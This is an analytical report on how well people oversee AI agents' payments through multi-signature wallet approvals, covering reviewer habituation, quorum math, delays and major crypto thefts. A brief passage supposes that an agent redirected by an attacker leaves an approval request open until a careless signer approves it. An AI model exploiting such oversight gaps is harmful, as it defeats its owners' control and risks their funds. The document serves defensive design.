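General leniency does not seem to explain this. In January 2025, reviewers in the same projects approved 30.7% of agents' changes and 37.8% of human developers' changes. By June, their approval rate was about ten points higher for agents' changes than for humans'. The typical change stayed about the same number of lines, so later changes were not obviously easier to review.

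Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains the rise in approval, mainly because reviewers who came to approve more often also wrote fewer comments. But better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, and an approval needs fewer comments than a request for changes. The agents' makers updated them during the period, so reviewers may have approved more because the code had fewer faults. The researchers had no measure of code quality, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved. Approval did follow a reviewer's experience more closely than the date, which counts against a general improvement in the agents, but for any one reviewer the two rise together and are hard to separate.

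The usage records therefore don't settle the question. Anthropic's experiment is better evidence of habituation because every tester saw a command that should be refused, regardless of how well the agent had behaved before.

For a wallet, justified trust can be nearly as dangerous as habituation. Suppose one $300 payment in 10,000 is fraudulent. The expected loss per payment is three cents, while half a minute of checking costs 25 cents if the owner's time is worth $30 an hour, so she can reasonably stop checking. At the same fraud rate, a $100,000 payment has an expected loss of ten dollars, and a check that reliably caught fraud would be worth 40 times its cost. But she may skip that check too, out of a habit formed on small payments. An agent's good record also gives little protection once an attacker has redirected it, and a patient attacker can wait until she trusts the agent.

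### Wallet signatures and bank transfers

Few studies examine how people confirm payments, and none of those described here involve an AI agent. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Qin and Duan, 2026) begins with a survey of 50 people, most of them experienced wallet users. Of these, 78% said they check the amount when signing and 71% said they check the recipient, but few said they look at the network or the expiry time. These habits would catch a payment to an unfamiliar address but not the coffee permit, whose amount and recipient were correct.

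Qin and Duan then showed 30 people eight simulated requests from the MetaMask wallet and asked which they would sign. Twelve would have signed a phishing request, thirteen a request from a suspicious contract, and fourteen an ordinary login to the marketplace OpenSea. With so few people, these differences could easily be due to chance, so the participants may hardly have distinguished the two risky requests from the login.

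Twelve participants would also have signed an unlimited permission to take their tokens, and thirteen would have signed a limited one. They rated the unlimited permission as much riskier, at 4.3 on a five-point scale against 2.9 for the limited one, but recognising the risk was apparently not enough to make them refuse. Since they had no tokens at stake and no reason of their own to sign, the study may be a poor guide to how often they would sign in real life.

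In another experiment, with 128 people, Qin and Duan compared an ordinary wallet screen with their own prototype, which translates a request into plain language and points out risks. People who used the prototype identified risky signatures more accurately and reported less mental effort. This fits the results of Hossain and colleagues, although both teams were testing screens they had designed.

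Nobody in these studies had to compare a long address with a trusted copy, the check a hardware signer depends on when an attacker has replaced a supplier's address. *EthClipper* (2021) describes an attack that substitutes a similar-looking address. It quotes a wallet maker's security representative, who believed that most users check only the first and last characters or none at all. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that the attack with eight matching characters might often succeed.

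The most encouraging result comes from a small online banking study for *IntegriScreen* (2020). Participants copied the details of bank transfers into web forms while a phone monitored the computer's screen. The computer tried to tamper with their entries 56 times, and for most types of tampering, more than 90% of the attempts were detected. But the participants had just typed the account number and amount themselves, with the correct details in front of them. An owner who approves an agent's payment has typed nothing, and unless she looks up the supplier's details herself, she has nothing to compare the screen with.

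### From commands to payments

A payment is in some ways easier to judge than a command. People can understand an amount and a supplier's name without technical knowledge, while a short command can run a long program that the approval prompt doesn't show. Even so, about a third of the people who decided everything in Yan's study approved a purchase that nobody had asked for, although the price was shown. The two purchases in the study, at $12 and $25, are the closest these experiments come to an agent's payment, and they would often fall below an approval limit.

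People may also take more care with their own money than Anthropic's testers took with a stranger's files. This is plausible for someone who runs an agent from a personal wallet, but less so for the research firm's staff, who approve payments from their employer's account while trying to do other work. Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts in their own projects, where a mistake can lose them days of work, but nobody knows how many of those approvals were mistakes.

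The rarity of fraud is a greater concern, because people may catch a smaller share of harmful requests when fewer requests are harmful. In the study of four screens, half of the requests were harmful, and people caught between 45% and 76% of the harmful ones. In Yan's study, seven of 18 requests were overreach, and participants who decided every request caught 60% of the overreach. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command per session and caught 14% of these commands. The three studies differ in many other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive. But most wallet owners would see far fewer fraudulent requests than these participants did.

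It is also uncertain how quickly an owner would tire. With a $25 approval limit, the example owner signs ten payments a day and would reach her fiftieth in five days. With a $100 limit, she would take 25 days. Anthropic counted prompts within one session, so its results do not show whether attention recovers overnight or whether the habit of approving builds up over weeks. None of these experiments compared using a fingerprint on a phone with pressing a button on a hardware signer. Having to find and unlock the signer might make people stop and read, or it might become routine.

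A firm could test its own signers by occasionally adding a false payment to the queue, addressed to an account it controls so that a mistaken signature would cost only the network fee. It would need to count the genuine payments that staff refuse as well as the false ones they catch, and to continue for months, since a single test on a quiet morning would miss the effect of fatigue. Staff would soon learn that some requests are tests, which might give them a reason to keep reading the requests.

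## How quorum size affects scrutiny and waiting time

If one person misses most harmful requests, a natural remedy is to ask several people. But a quorum counts only approvals, so a wallet with more signers than the quorum requires can make a payment even if one of them objects. The number of signers also affects how long a payment waits, and arrangements that shorten the wait often weaken the check.

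### Spare signers and harmful requests

Suppose the agent signs every request, the wallet asks all m people who hold keys, and k of their approvals complete the quorum. Each person independently approves a harmful request with probability a. The wallet blocks the request only if fewer than k people approve it, which happens with probability

P(blocked) = Σ C(m, j) · aʲ · (1 − a)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, 1, …, k − 1

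where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of m. Among Anthropic's testers, a was 0.864. At that rate, one required reviewer blocks 13.6% of harmful requests, and two who must both agree block 1 − a², or 25.3%.

Safe's recommended quorums are much worse at blocking harmful requests. In a 2-of-3 wallet with one agent key, a request is blocked only if both people refuse, which has a probability of (1 − a)², or 1.8%. In a 3-of-5 wallet, at least three of the four people must refuse, and the probability is 0.9%. In a 5-of-7 wallet, at least three of the six people must refuse, and the probability is 3.6%. The spare signers keep the wallet usable after someone loses a key, but they also make it easier for a harmful request to get enough approvals.

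The results are very different if the signers are more careful. The other two catch rates in this table come from the people who decided every action in Yan's study (59.6%) and the volunteers who used the fullest screen in Hossain and colleagues' study (75.8%).

| Whose approval is enough | Blocked if each person catches 13.6% | If each catches 59.6% | If each catches 75.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only person asked | 13.6% | 59.6% | 75.8% |
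| Two people, both required | 25.3% | 83.7% | 94.2% |
| Any one of two (2-of-3) | 1.8% | 35.5% | 57.5% |
| Any two of four (3-of-5) | 0.9% | 46.8% | 75.2% |
| Any four of six (5-of-7) | 3.6% | 81.5% | 96.7% |

A 5-of-7 wallet blocks more harmful requests than a single reviewer if each person catches more than about 35% of them. For a 3-of-5 wallet, the threshold is about 77%, because three of the four people reviewing a request have to refuse it to block it. A 2-of-3 wallet never does better than a single reviewer. A firm whose signers approve requests with little scrutiny would therefore gain more from a better approval screen than from any of these quorums.

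These figures are illustrative, because the rates come from coding and from simulated tasks, and signers who look at the same altered screen will not err independently. People may also check less carefully when they expect a colleague to check too, which would lower every catch rate in the table.

### Letting one refusal stop a payment

If any refusal counts as a veto, the wallet blocks a harmful request with probability 1 − aᵐ, where a is the chance that each person approves the request and m is the number of people asked. Each extra person raises the probability of blocking it. At the testers' approval rate of 74.7%, the three wallets, which ask one, two and three people, would block 25.3%, 44.2% and 58.3% of harmful requests.

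A veto also stops more genuine payments. Suppose each signer independently refused 3% of genuine payments, the refusal rate Anthropic reports for Claude Code's permission prompts. Six signers with vetoes would then stop 16.7% of them. The example owner's $25 limit sends ten payments a day for approval, so her firm would have to resolve between one and two wrongly blocked payments a day on average.

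The firm could also use an intermediate rule, treating the first k replies as final and paying only if all of them are approvals. Spare signers would then replace absent colleagues but could not overrule one who had refused.

| Quorum | Harmful requests blocked if k approvals suffice | If the first k replies must all be approvals | If everyone must approve | Genuine payments blocked if everyone must approve |
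|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 1.8% | 13.6% | 25.3% | 5.9% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.9% | 25.3% | 44.2% | 11.5% |
| 5-of-7 | 3.6% | 44.2% | 58.3% | 16.7% |

The middle rule adds no waiting time because the wallet needs k replies anyway. But the first people to reply may be the ones who check least.

Safe accounts have no built-in veto, and a request stays in the queue after a signer declines it. Safe's *Reject and Delete Transactions* lists three ways to remove a request. The owners can replace it with a different transaction or cancel it with an empty one, and both are ordinary transactions that need the full quorum. The proposer can also delete it from the queue, but any existing signatures remain valid. In a wallet where the agent proposes payments, this means the agent can delete them.

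In the 2-of-3 and 3-of-5 wallets, the people whose refusals block a payment also hold enough keys to cancel it. In the 5-of-7 wallet, three people can block a payment, but they need two more signers to cancel it because cancelling takes five signatures.

A guard could provide a real veto by rejecting any transaction that an owner has marked. Any owner with this power could then halt the wallet, and so could a thief who stole that owner's key. The firm would need a way to remove an owner without letting that owner veto the removal.

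Another approach is to delay a payment after the quorum has approved it, so that a dissenting signer has time to object. Starting the countdown too early can remove that time. In CodeHawks' *MultiSig Timelock* (2025), a training contest for people learning to audit blockchain programs, the wallet started its countdown when somebody proposed a transaction. If a payment with a 24-hour delay was proposed at noon on Monday and received its last signature on Tuesday afternoon, anyone could execute it immediately. The entry recommends starting the countdown when the transaction reaches its quorum.

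Members of a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) govern it by voting. On Goverland, a platform for DAOs, a plan for recovering a DAO's shared Safe wallet relies on a veto window and a high quorum to stop malicious recovery attempts.

### Scrutiny against lost keys

The simplest way to give everyone a veto is to require every key, but then one lost key locks up the money. Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, model this choice. They write τ for the quorum as a fraction of all the keys, p(τ) for the chance that the owner can still reach it, and q(τ) for the chance that an attacker can. If the owner cannot reach the quorum, she loses the wallet's whole value V. If both can reach it, each has an even chance of getting the money. Her expected loss is

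L(τ) = V/2 · p(τ) · q(τ) + V · (1 − p(τ))

The paper assumes that p = 1 − uτ²/2 and q = 1 − wτ²/2, where u and w set how quickly a higher quorum shuts out the owner and the attacker, respectively. The loss is then smallest at τ = √((w − u)/(uw)). With the paper's example values, u = 1 and w = 2.5, τ is about 0.77, so the best choice for a wallet with five keys would be 4-of-5.

Better protection against thieves raises w, and better protection against accidental loss lowers u. Both changes raise the best quorum. In the model, a higher quorum becomes more worthwhile for someone who has just put her keys in a safe, because it now shuts out the attacker more effectively and burdens her no more than before. She might nonetheless feel able to relax the quorum.

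2-of-3 and 4-of-6 quorums can differ greatly in human review, although the model treats them as equivalent because both need two-thirds of the keys. If the agent holds one key and each human reviewer catches 75.8% of harmful requests, a 2-of-3 wallet blocks 57.5% of those requests and a 4-of-6 wallet blocks 90.5%. The model also relies on assumed chances of keys being lost or stolen, so it is better for understanding the trade-off than for choosing an exact quorum.

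Ray and Saraswathi's other result is more useful for agent wallets. When both owner and attacker lose access to keys over time, the best quorum starts high and falls later, and Bitcoin can enforce such a schedule with time locks. A firm could require all three of its keys at first and allow any two after a month without a payment. Staff would keep their vetoes in normal use, and a lost key would lock the money for a month instead of permanently. Staff would have to cancel refused payments before the month was up, since two signers might then approve one. In the model, if an attacker collects keys much faster than the owner loses them, the quorum should rise over time instead.

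### How long a quorum takes to sign

A simple model also works for delay. Suppose each person takes 60 minutes to reply on average, and her reply time follows an exponential distribution, which means that she is as likely to reply in the next minute after a long wait as after a short one. The average wait for k replies from m people is

60 × (1/m + 1/(m − 1) + … + 1/(m − k + 1)) minutes

With four people, the first reply takes 60/4 = 15 minutes on average. Three people remain, so the next reply takes another 60/3 = 20 minutes. A 3-of-5 wallet with one agent key therefore needs an average of 35 minutes to get its two human approvals.

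| Quorum | Average wait for enough replies | Chance of having them within an hour | Average wait for everyone | Chance that everyone replies within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 30 minutes | 86% | 90 minutes | 40% |
| 3-of-5 | 35 minutes | 86% | 125 minutes | 16% |
| 5-of-7 | 57 minutes | 61% | 147 minutes | 6% |

Spare signers shorten the wait. Payments from the 2-of-3 wallet wait half as long as those from a wallet with only one person, because either of its two people can approve them. If everyone has a veto, every approved payment has to wait for the slowest person, and the wait is two and a half to four times as long.

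Computers account for very little of the waiting time, even in wallets that split a key among many machines. *Crossroads* (2026), which describes a system for moving assets between blockchains, reports a test of this kind of signing in which three machines took 0.82 seconds with a network delay of 100 milliseconds. The slowest case, with fifteen machines and a one-second delay, took 44 seconds.

### Measured delays

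Safe says only that approvals for an agent's payments can take minutes or hours. Threshold Network's *How fast do the five Safes move today?* gives actual times for five Safe accounts belonging to the project's DAO. Those accounts had human signers and involved no AI agent, and the page is undated.

| Safe | Quorum | Transactions | Median time to execution | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
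| Council | 6-of-9 | 434 | 10 h 42 min | 11 h 37 min | 7 h 18 min |
| Treasury | 5-of-9 | 735 | 8 h 45 min | 9 h 51 min | 6 h 46 min |
| IG | 5-of-9 | 95 | 7 h 16 min | 8 h 36 min | 6 h 35 min |
| MG | 5-of-8 | 193 | 2 h 18 min | 7 h 8 min | 8 h 37 min |
| Foundation | 6-of-10 | 20 | 15 h 10 min | 11 h 41 min | 7 h 53 min |

Almost all transactions executed within one block of the last signature, so nearly all the delay came from waiting for people to sign. Each Safe had a "power signer" who started 30–60% of the proposals, and work stalled when that person was asleep.

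If whoever proposes a transaction signs it immediately, these means imply, under the exponential model, that people took 9 to 16 hours on average to reply. With an average reply time of 12 hours, approval would take about 6, 7 and 11 hours for the 2-of-3, 3-of-5 and 5-of-7 agent wallets, or 18, 25 and 29 hours if everyone had to approve. An agent's owner may reply faster than a DAO's committee, especially if her phone alerts her, but the 60-minute assumption looks optimistic.

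The two 6-signature wallets had the longest median waits, as expected. But different people ran the five wallets, and one wallet made only 20 transactions, so the table cannot show how much of the difference the quorum caused.

A larger quorum caused delays at Arbitrum, a blockchain network whose DAO elected twelve people to make its payments. The post-mortem in Arbitrum Multisig Support Service's *MSS for Arbitrum* calls the 9-of-12 arrangement "secure, but slow" and suggests 3-of-5 or 5-of-7 instead. One of the elected signers blamed most of the early delays on a few colleagues who were slow to approve.

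The model supports that signer's explanation. With 60-minute replies and no agent key, a 9-of-12 wallet waits 76 minutes on average and a 5-of-7 wallet waits 66, so changing the quorum saves little time. But if two of the twelve signers never reply, the 9-of-12 wallet waits 116 minutes. Replacing those two would help more than shrinking the group, and the post-mortem also recommends promptly removing unresponsive signers. Paying people to sign did not guarantee quick replies. In May 2025, the service was budgeting $17,000 a month for ten signers.

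Code review provides a longer record of people checking AI agents' work. In Yu and colleagues' study, the median time from an agent's proposal to a person's review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each reviewer's history to 13.5 hours in the later half. The researchers think that reviewers had built up a backlog or were putting routine changes aside, rather than reading more slowly. They found no significant relationship between waiting time and approval. A firm should not assume that a co-signer who takes longer to sign has checked the transaction more carefully.

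### Requests that arrive at night

The exponential model leaves out sleep. If all the signers live in one time zone and are unavailable eight hours a night, a third of the requests from an agent that works around the clock will arrive overnight and wait an average of four hours before anyone can look at them. Averaged over all requests, this adds at least 80 minutes, more than the table's 57-minute wait for a 5-of-7 wallet. Having signers in several time zones can avoid much of this delay, as long as enough of them are awake at any moment to complete the quorum.

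Some organisations set deadlines for their signers. The Ethereum Foundation's *Multisig SOP* requires them to be ready to review and approve a transaction within 48 hours, or 24 in an emergency. Threshold Network's *Urgent Response and Multisig Signing Procedures* asks members to acknowledge an urgent alert within two hours and includes a plan for weekly shifts of four people. The network's wallets need five signatures for treasury payments and six for control of its contracts, so the people on duty cannot complete either quorum on their own. Parts of the procedure, including the deadline for signing, are still undecided.

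Software can add to the wait. If the server behind Safe's queue fails, proposals and signatures may be delayed until it is working again. Safe's *Harbour* describes an alternative that stores pending transactions and signatures on a blockchain.

### Expired offers and old signatures

A supplier's quote may expire before the signatures arrive. Half of the agent payments that You et al. decoded had less than five minutes of validity left when redeemed. If signers take 60 minutes to reply on average, a 2-of-3 wallet would get its human approval within five minutes only 15% of the time, a 3-of-5 wallet 3% of the time, and a 5-of-7 wallet about 0.05% of the time. These small machine payments therefore depend on automatic signing.

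Some blockchains impose short deadlines of their own. According to OtterSec's *Solana Multisig Security* (2025), an ordinary Solana transaction refers to a recent block, and the network rejects the transaction once that block is no longer among the latest 151. This usually takes about a minute. Teams that need longer can replace the recent block with a stored value called a durable nonce, and the signed transaction then stays valid until somebody uses it or changes the value. This gives people time to review a payment, but an outdated approval also remains usable.

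A requester should not be able to choose how long an approval request stays open. Zellic's *Time-out is bundled with the multisig request*, an audit finding about a trading platform, describes a wallet that allowed this. A malicious member could submit a request that practically never expired, leaving plenty of time to compromise the other signers. Removing that member from the wallet would not have cancelled the request. The developers replaced the adjustable time limit with a fixed one that the main contract enforces. An agent redirected by an attacker could exploit the same weakness by leaving a request open until a tired or careless signer approved it.

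### Price movements

Prices can also move while a transaction waits for approval. Suppose the research firm holds ether, and its agent requests a swap of $300 worth for a stablecoin. If the price of ether typically moves by 3% in a day and behaves like a random walk, the typical movement grows with the square root of the waiting time. The value of the ether would typically change by about $1.40 over the 35 minutes of the 3-of-5 example and by about $5.80 over the Treasury Safe's average of 9 hours 51 minutes.

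The price may move in the firm's favour while the request waits, but a swap usually sets a minimum that the wallet will accept in return. If the price falls below that minimum before the swap is approved, the swap fails and the signers have to start again. A lower minimum makes failure less likely, but it also authorises a worse price.

The Arbitrum service had this problem on a larger scale because it held the network's own token, ARB, but owed people fixed dollar amounts. In May 2025, its payroll wallet held 131,209 ARB, worth about $51,000, and was about $34,000 short of its remaining bills. The signers later paid their June bills early in case the token fell further. In their post-mortem, they recommend converting money into stablecoins in advance and adding a margin to budgets. An agent's owner can avoid most of the problem by keeping the agent's spending money in the same currency as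 its bills.

### One payment at the head of the queue

Safe gives every transaction from the account a number, called a nonce. According to Safe's *Transaction queue*, only the transaction with the next number after the last executed one can go ahead. If a $300 payment for computing time is waiting for a signature, the eight $40 dataset payments behind it must wait too, even if people have already signed them all. Payments under a spending limit go through a module and do not join this queue.

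Refusing the $300 payment does not release the others. The owners have to execute another transaction in its place, which also needs a quorum. In the 3-of-5 example, a cancellation would take another 35 minutes on average.

If a quote expires while its payment is waiting, the agent can get a new quote and submit the new payment under the old one's transaction number, so that the firm cannot pay both. Safe's *Why are transactions with the same nonce conflicting with each other?* explains that when two waiting transactions have the same number, executing one invalidates the other. Until one of them executes, though, anyone with enough signatures for the old payment can still submit it.

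Other designs avoid the queue. *AIP-123* describes "orderless" transactions, which the Aptos blockchain accepts in any sequence as long as their nonces have not been used recently, so one undecided payment does not delay the others. But the order sometimes matters. If a wallet has to swap ether for a stablecoin before it can pay a bill, the agent would have to wait for the swap before sending the payment.

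### Emergencies

The wait for signatures is most dangerous when the transaction is meant to stop a theft. In April 2026 an attacker tricked a system run by KelpDAO, which issues a token backed by deposited ether, into releasing 116,500 of the tokens in one transaction. KelpDAO paused its contracts 46 minutes later, according to the crypto company Galaxy. The pause blocked two further attempts but came far too late to stop the first. After an attack on the exchange Balancer in November 2025, another DAO, StakeWise, used its multi-signature wallet to recover about $19 million of tokens in 90 minutes, the news site AMBCrypto reported.

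More complicated responses take longer. Arbitrum's Security Council, a group of signers with emergency powers, froze 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, from the KelpDAO theft. The Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) dates the freeze to 11:26 p.m. Eastern time on 21 April, but The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) had reported it almost a day before that time. If the Council meant 20 April, the freeze came about 58 hours after the theft. The signers had to agree on an unusual change to the network, so signing probably took only a small part of that time.

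Protective actions can have a lower quorum than payments. *Emergency Procedures*, a guide for teams that share a wallet, sets a target of under two hours for pausing a system and notes that the quorum for this is often lower. Recon's *The Right Way To Multisig* recommends modules that let a single signer take protective steps the owners approved beforehand, such as cancelling a standing permission to take tokens. For an agent's wallet, one person could be allowed to cut the allowance to zero, while restoring it would take the full quorum. A thief who stole that person's key could use it to interrupt the agent's work but not to take the money.

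### Payments that can wait

Payments with a fixed price and a known due date are the easiest to delay. A monthly bill, a contractor's invoice or a grant instalment can usually wait two days, and if the firm pays in a stablecoin, the price hardly moves in the meantime.

Database queries and most trades cannot wait for a person to approve them. In trading, the price may have moved before anyone reads the request. Caps and lists of permitted recipients have to control this spending instead.

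Computing time falls in between. If the agent orders it only when it runs out, it loses work for every hour it waits, and the signers will feel pressure to approve quickly. An agent that can predict its needs could ask in advance. In a 3-of-5 wallet whose signers take an average of 12 hours to reply, approval takes an average of seven hours, but the agent would have to ask about 17 hours ahead to get its signatures on time in 95% of cases. The supplier's quote would also have to stay valid that long.

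## What thefts from multi-signature wallets show

Adding signers raises the chance of catching a harmful request if the signers make their mistakes independently. In four large cryptocurrency thefts, the signers' mistakes were not independent. Each victim required several people to sign, and the thieves collected enough valid signatures from people who did not know what they were authorising. No AI agent took part, but WazirX, Radiant Capital and Bybit were all using Safe, the software behind the research firm's wallet, and an agent's owner would rely on the same kinds of screens and messages as their staff did.

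### Signing away control

In *Update on WazirX Incident*, the custody company Liminal gives its account of the theft from the Indian exchange WazirX, whose wallet it helped run. In *Post-mortem*, the lending platform Radiant Capital describes the theft it suffered. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) examine the theft from the exchange Bybit in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) reconstructs the theft from Drift, a trading and lending platform on the Solana blockchain.

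| Victim | Date | Loss | Signatures required | What signers thought they were approving | What they authorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WazirX | 18 July 2024 | Over $230 million | 4-of-6 | Ordinary token transfers | A transfer of control over the wallet |
| Radiant Capital | 16 October 2024 | About $50 million | 3-of-11 | A routine adjustment to token issuance | A takeover of its lending contracts |
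| Bybit | 21 February 2025 | Over $1.4 billion | At least three | A routine transfer | Replacement of the wallet's program |
| Drift | 1 April 2026 | About $285 million | 2-of-5 | Not fully known | A transfer of administrative control |

The figure for WazirX's loss comes from the exchange's own statement, reproduced in Nairametrics' *WazirX team releases full findings on the 230 million hack* (2024). Halborn's *Explained the Radiant Capital Hack October 2024* gives Radiant's quorum and puts its loss at $53 million. COIN360 describes the routine adjustment Radiant's signers were making.

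In all four cases, the signers signed away control, and the thieves then took the money without needing more signatures. At Drift, they made 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes. A transaction that hands over control may move no money, so an approval limit based on amount might not send it to a person for review. A signer who looks closely only at large amounts may also approve it.

### One source for every signer

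The Bybit theft has the best-supported explanation. Attackers took over a developer's machine at Safe and altered the web interface that Bybit's signers used. Sygnia, a forensic firm, reached this conclusion in an interim report covered by The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). DL News reports that a second firm, Verichains, agreed. Bybit had hired both firms and stood to benefit if they cleared its own systems. However, AAP's *Bybit Confirms Security Integrity Amid Safe (Wallet) Incident*, which carries Bybit's statement, notes that Safe also acknowledged the compromise.

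According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the signers saw what looked like a legitimate transfer to the intended destination. The altered code acted only on particular Bybit wallets, so other Safe customers had no reason to raise an alarm. Syed, Khan and Akrama (2026) explain in *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* that the signatures replaced the wallet's program with the attackers' code.

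Radiant's three signers were long-standing developers who worked in different places and used hardware signers, according to The Record's *Crypto platform Radiant Capital says $50 million in digital coins stolen*. Malware on their computers displayed legitimate data while they signed something else. The security firm Mandiant traced the theft to a file sent by someone posing as a former contractor, according to The Record's *North Korean hackers behind $50 million crypto heist of Radiant Capital*. A developer then passed the file to colleagues for comment, according to *One PDF, $50M Gone* by OneKey, a company that sells hardware signers. Working in different places, which protected the team against burglary, did not help once they all opened the same file.

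Radiant's team had also simulated its transactions and checked their data, but Crowdfund Insider's *Radiant Capital Shares Update After Sophisticated Cyberattack Leading to $50M in Losses* reports that these checks revealed no obvious discrepancy. If the developers ran the checks on the infected computers, the checks relied on the same machines that displayed the transactions. The only visible signs of the attack were small glitches and error messages.

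WazirX and Liminal, which each have a strong reason to blame the other, still disagree about how the WazirX theft happened. The exchange held five of the six keys and Liminal held one, which it used to sign automatically once enough WazirX staff had signed. Liminal blames three compromised devices at WazirX. It says that its system rejected two earlier transactions because their contents had changed and that a third failed on the blockchain, but that the attacker kept the signatures and used them later. WazirX at first blamed a mismatch between Liminal's interface and what its staff signed, PYMNTS reported. It later said that no signer's machine had been compromised and that Liminal's list of permitted addresses should have blocked the transaction, according to Inc42's *WazirX's Crypto Heist*. On either account, three people trusted details that did not match what they signed.

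At Drift, the deception seems to have been in the requests themselves. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* explains that two of the five members of Drift's Security Council, which controlled the platform's settings, unwittingly signed a transfer of control in advance. BitPinas' *Drift Protocol Hack Explained* reports Drift's preliminary finding that the attackers had spent six months on social engineering, or deceiving people to gain access. BlockSec's account of what the two members saw is tentative because BlockSec wrote it before Drift had published a full post-mortem.

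### Why more signers would have added little

A simple model shows how a shared source of error limits a quorum. Suppose a fraction c of harmful requests come with a false display that deceives every signer. For the rest, k people must all approve, and each independently approves a harmful request with probability a. The wallet then blocks a harmful request with probability

P(blocked) = (1 − c)(1 − aᵏ)

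Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved 24.2% of harmful requests on the fullest screen. If a is 24.2% and c is 20%, one signer blocks 61% of harmful requests, two block 75%, three block 79% and four block just under 80%. No number of signers can block more than 80%. The value of c is invented, and it could be much higher against thieves who choose their target and prepare for weeks.

Having more signers than a wallet requires can make it less secure by giving an attacker more people to try to deceive, as Halborn points out about Radiant's eleven signers. If an attacker had an independent 10% chance of deceiving each person, he would get three signatures 0.1% of the time from a group of three, 0.9% from a group of five and 9% from a group of eleven. Radiant's risk was probably higher because one file reached several of its developers, so the chances of deceiving each of them were not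 independent.

Another signer helps if she gets her information from a different source. One of the research firm's two staff could check payments in a different program, on a computer the agent cannot reach, against supplier details that did not come from the agent. Two people who rely on the agent's summary have much the same weakness as Bybit's three signers, even if their keys are on separate devices.

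### What might have stopped the thefts

**A trusted display.** A readable description on a separate device might well have stopped the thefts at Bybit, Radiant and WazirX. At Bybit, it would have had to show that the signers were replacing the wallet's program, which is hard to mistake for a transfer of ether. But having a hardware signer was not enough. Cobo, which sells competing custody services, says in ChainCatcher's *Analysis of the WazirX Theft Incident* that WazirX's signers trusted the web page and did not carefully compare it with the device.

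It is less certain that an accurate display would have helped at Drift. The platform was replacing a council member in the last week of March, and BlockSec suggests that signers are more likely to approve administrative requests during such a change. A signer who expected such a request might have read "transfer administrative control", compared it with a plausible message and signed anyway.

A delay with a right to cancel looks like the best remedy for Drift, which had no delay. The two transactions that handed over control went through within seconds of each other. BlockSec argues that a delay would have given people time to notice and block the transfer. The attacker had gathered signatures days before, but the approvals reached the blockchain only on 1 April. A countdown starting then would have given the other three members the full waiting period.

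After its theft, Radiant introduced a 72-hour wait for adjustments. A similar wait on control changes might also have helped WazirX and Bybit. But a wait only helps if somebody checks the pending change through a source the attacker has not altered and can cancel it without the signers who approved it. If Bybit's staff had checked a waiting transaction in the same false interface, they might have seen the same routine transfer.

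Liminal, which added the last signature to the WazirX transaction, was a separate company with its own key and rules. It says it signed because three WazirX employees had already done so and because the attacker had made the fields it checked look legitimate. If so, Liminal's check was less independent than it seemed, because Liminal controlled its own key but relied on information that the attacker had supplied.

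*Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* tested a check that compares a signed payment with a list of requirements. The test used 780 signed objects that allowed more than the buyer had approved. The check wrongly accepted 120 of them when the requirements came from the buyer's mandate, and 690 when the merchant wrote the requirements.

Blockaid, which sells an automated co-signer, claims its product could have protected Drift. This is plausible, because software can refuse every unexpected transfer of control, however convincing the message that comes with it. But it is easier to design the right rule after a theft than before one, and Drift also needed to make legitimate changes that week.

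### A verifier in every usable quorum

Syed and colleagues wrote their paper in response to a larger theft in which keys also seem to have stayed safe. Hackers took an estimated $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, according to The National's *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (2026). Starting late on 29 October 2026 UTC, the money left internet-connected wallets that process customer withdrawals. Binance preliminarily found that the attacker used an engineer's laptop to reach a service that could submit withdrawals. The exchange found no evidence of leaked private keys and said it had frozen about $3 billion with the help of stablecoin issuers and other partners.

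The researchers therefore ask how a wallet can refuse a bad withdrawal when the attacker controls the service that requests signatures. Their answer is a protocol called IWAP, which works as follows:

1. The customer confirms the recipient, amount, asset and network to an "intent authority", a service separate from the one that builds transactions. It sends a signed record of her choice directly to the participants who will check it.
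2. The withdrawal service builds the transaction. A checking participant decodes the exact data to be signed, compares every effect with the customer's record, and holds anything that does not match or that it cannot interpret.
3. The participant obtains recent evidence that the machines involved are running approved software. This evidence cannot stand in for the customer's consent.
4. The participant reserves the amount, plus the highest permitted fee, against one or more spending budgets, and marks the customer's request as used.
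5. Each signer confirms the reservation against the data it has decoded itself, and only then signs.

The fourth step succeeds only if U + x ≤ B, where U is the amount already reserved in the period, x is the new charge and B is the budget. The charge remains even if the payment appears to fail, because somebody may still be able to use the signature. According to Liminal, the WazirX attacker used a signature from a payment that had appeared to fail.

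Under the protocol, approvals for ordinary withdrawals cannot change the wallet's owners, program or lasting permissions. Those changes need a separate process. Syed and colleagues note that the substituted operation at Bybit was one of those changes. The separation seems useful for any agent wallet, even one that doesn't adopt the rest of the protocol.

The central requirement is that every quorum able to release a signature includes an honest participant who checks independently. A wallet with n keys and a quorum of m needs at least n − m + 1 such key holders, because with fewer, m others could sign without them. WazirX would have needed three of its six, Drift four of its five, and Radiant nine of its eleven. In the research firm's 2-of-3 wallet, both members of staff would have to check independently, because either one can complete a payment with the agent. The firm could instead make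 one verifier's signature compulsory, but then nobody could pay while the verifier was unavailable.

Syed and colleagues argue that, if this requirement holds, an attacker who controls the withdrawal service cannot change an authorised payment. Their protections rest on five assumptions in all:

1. The intent authority correctly establishes what the customer confirmed and that she has the money.
2. Every usable quorum includes honest enforcement of the rules.
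3. The system that records reservations never loses one or grants the same budget twice.
4. The decoding software correctly reports everything the transaction will do.
5. Separate safeguards protect changes to the rules, budgets, signers and recovery arrangements.

One shared administrator password could defeat several of these at once. The researchers also warn that any backup or emergency route would undo the protection if it skipped the checks.

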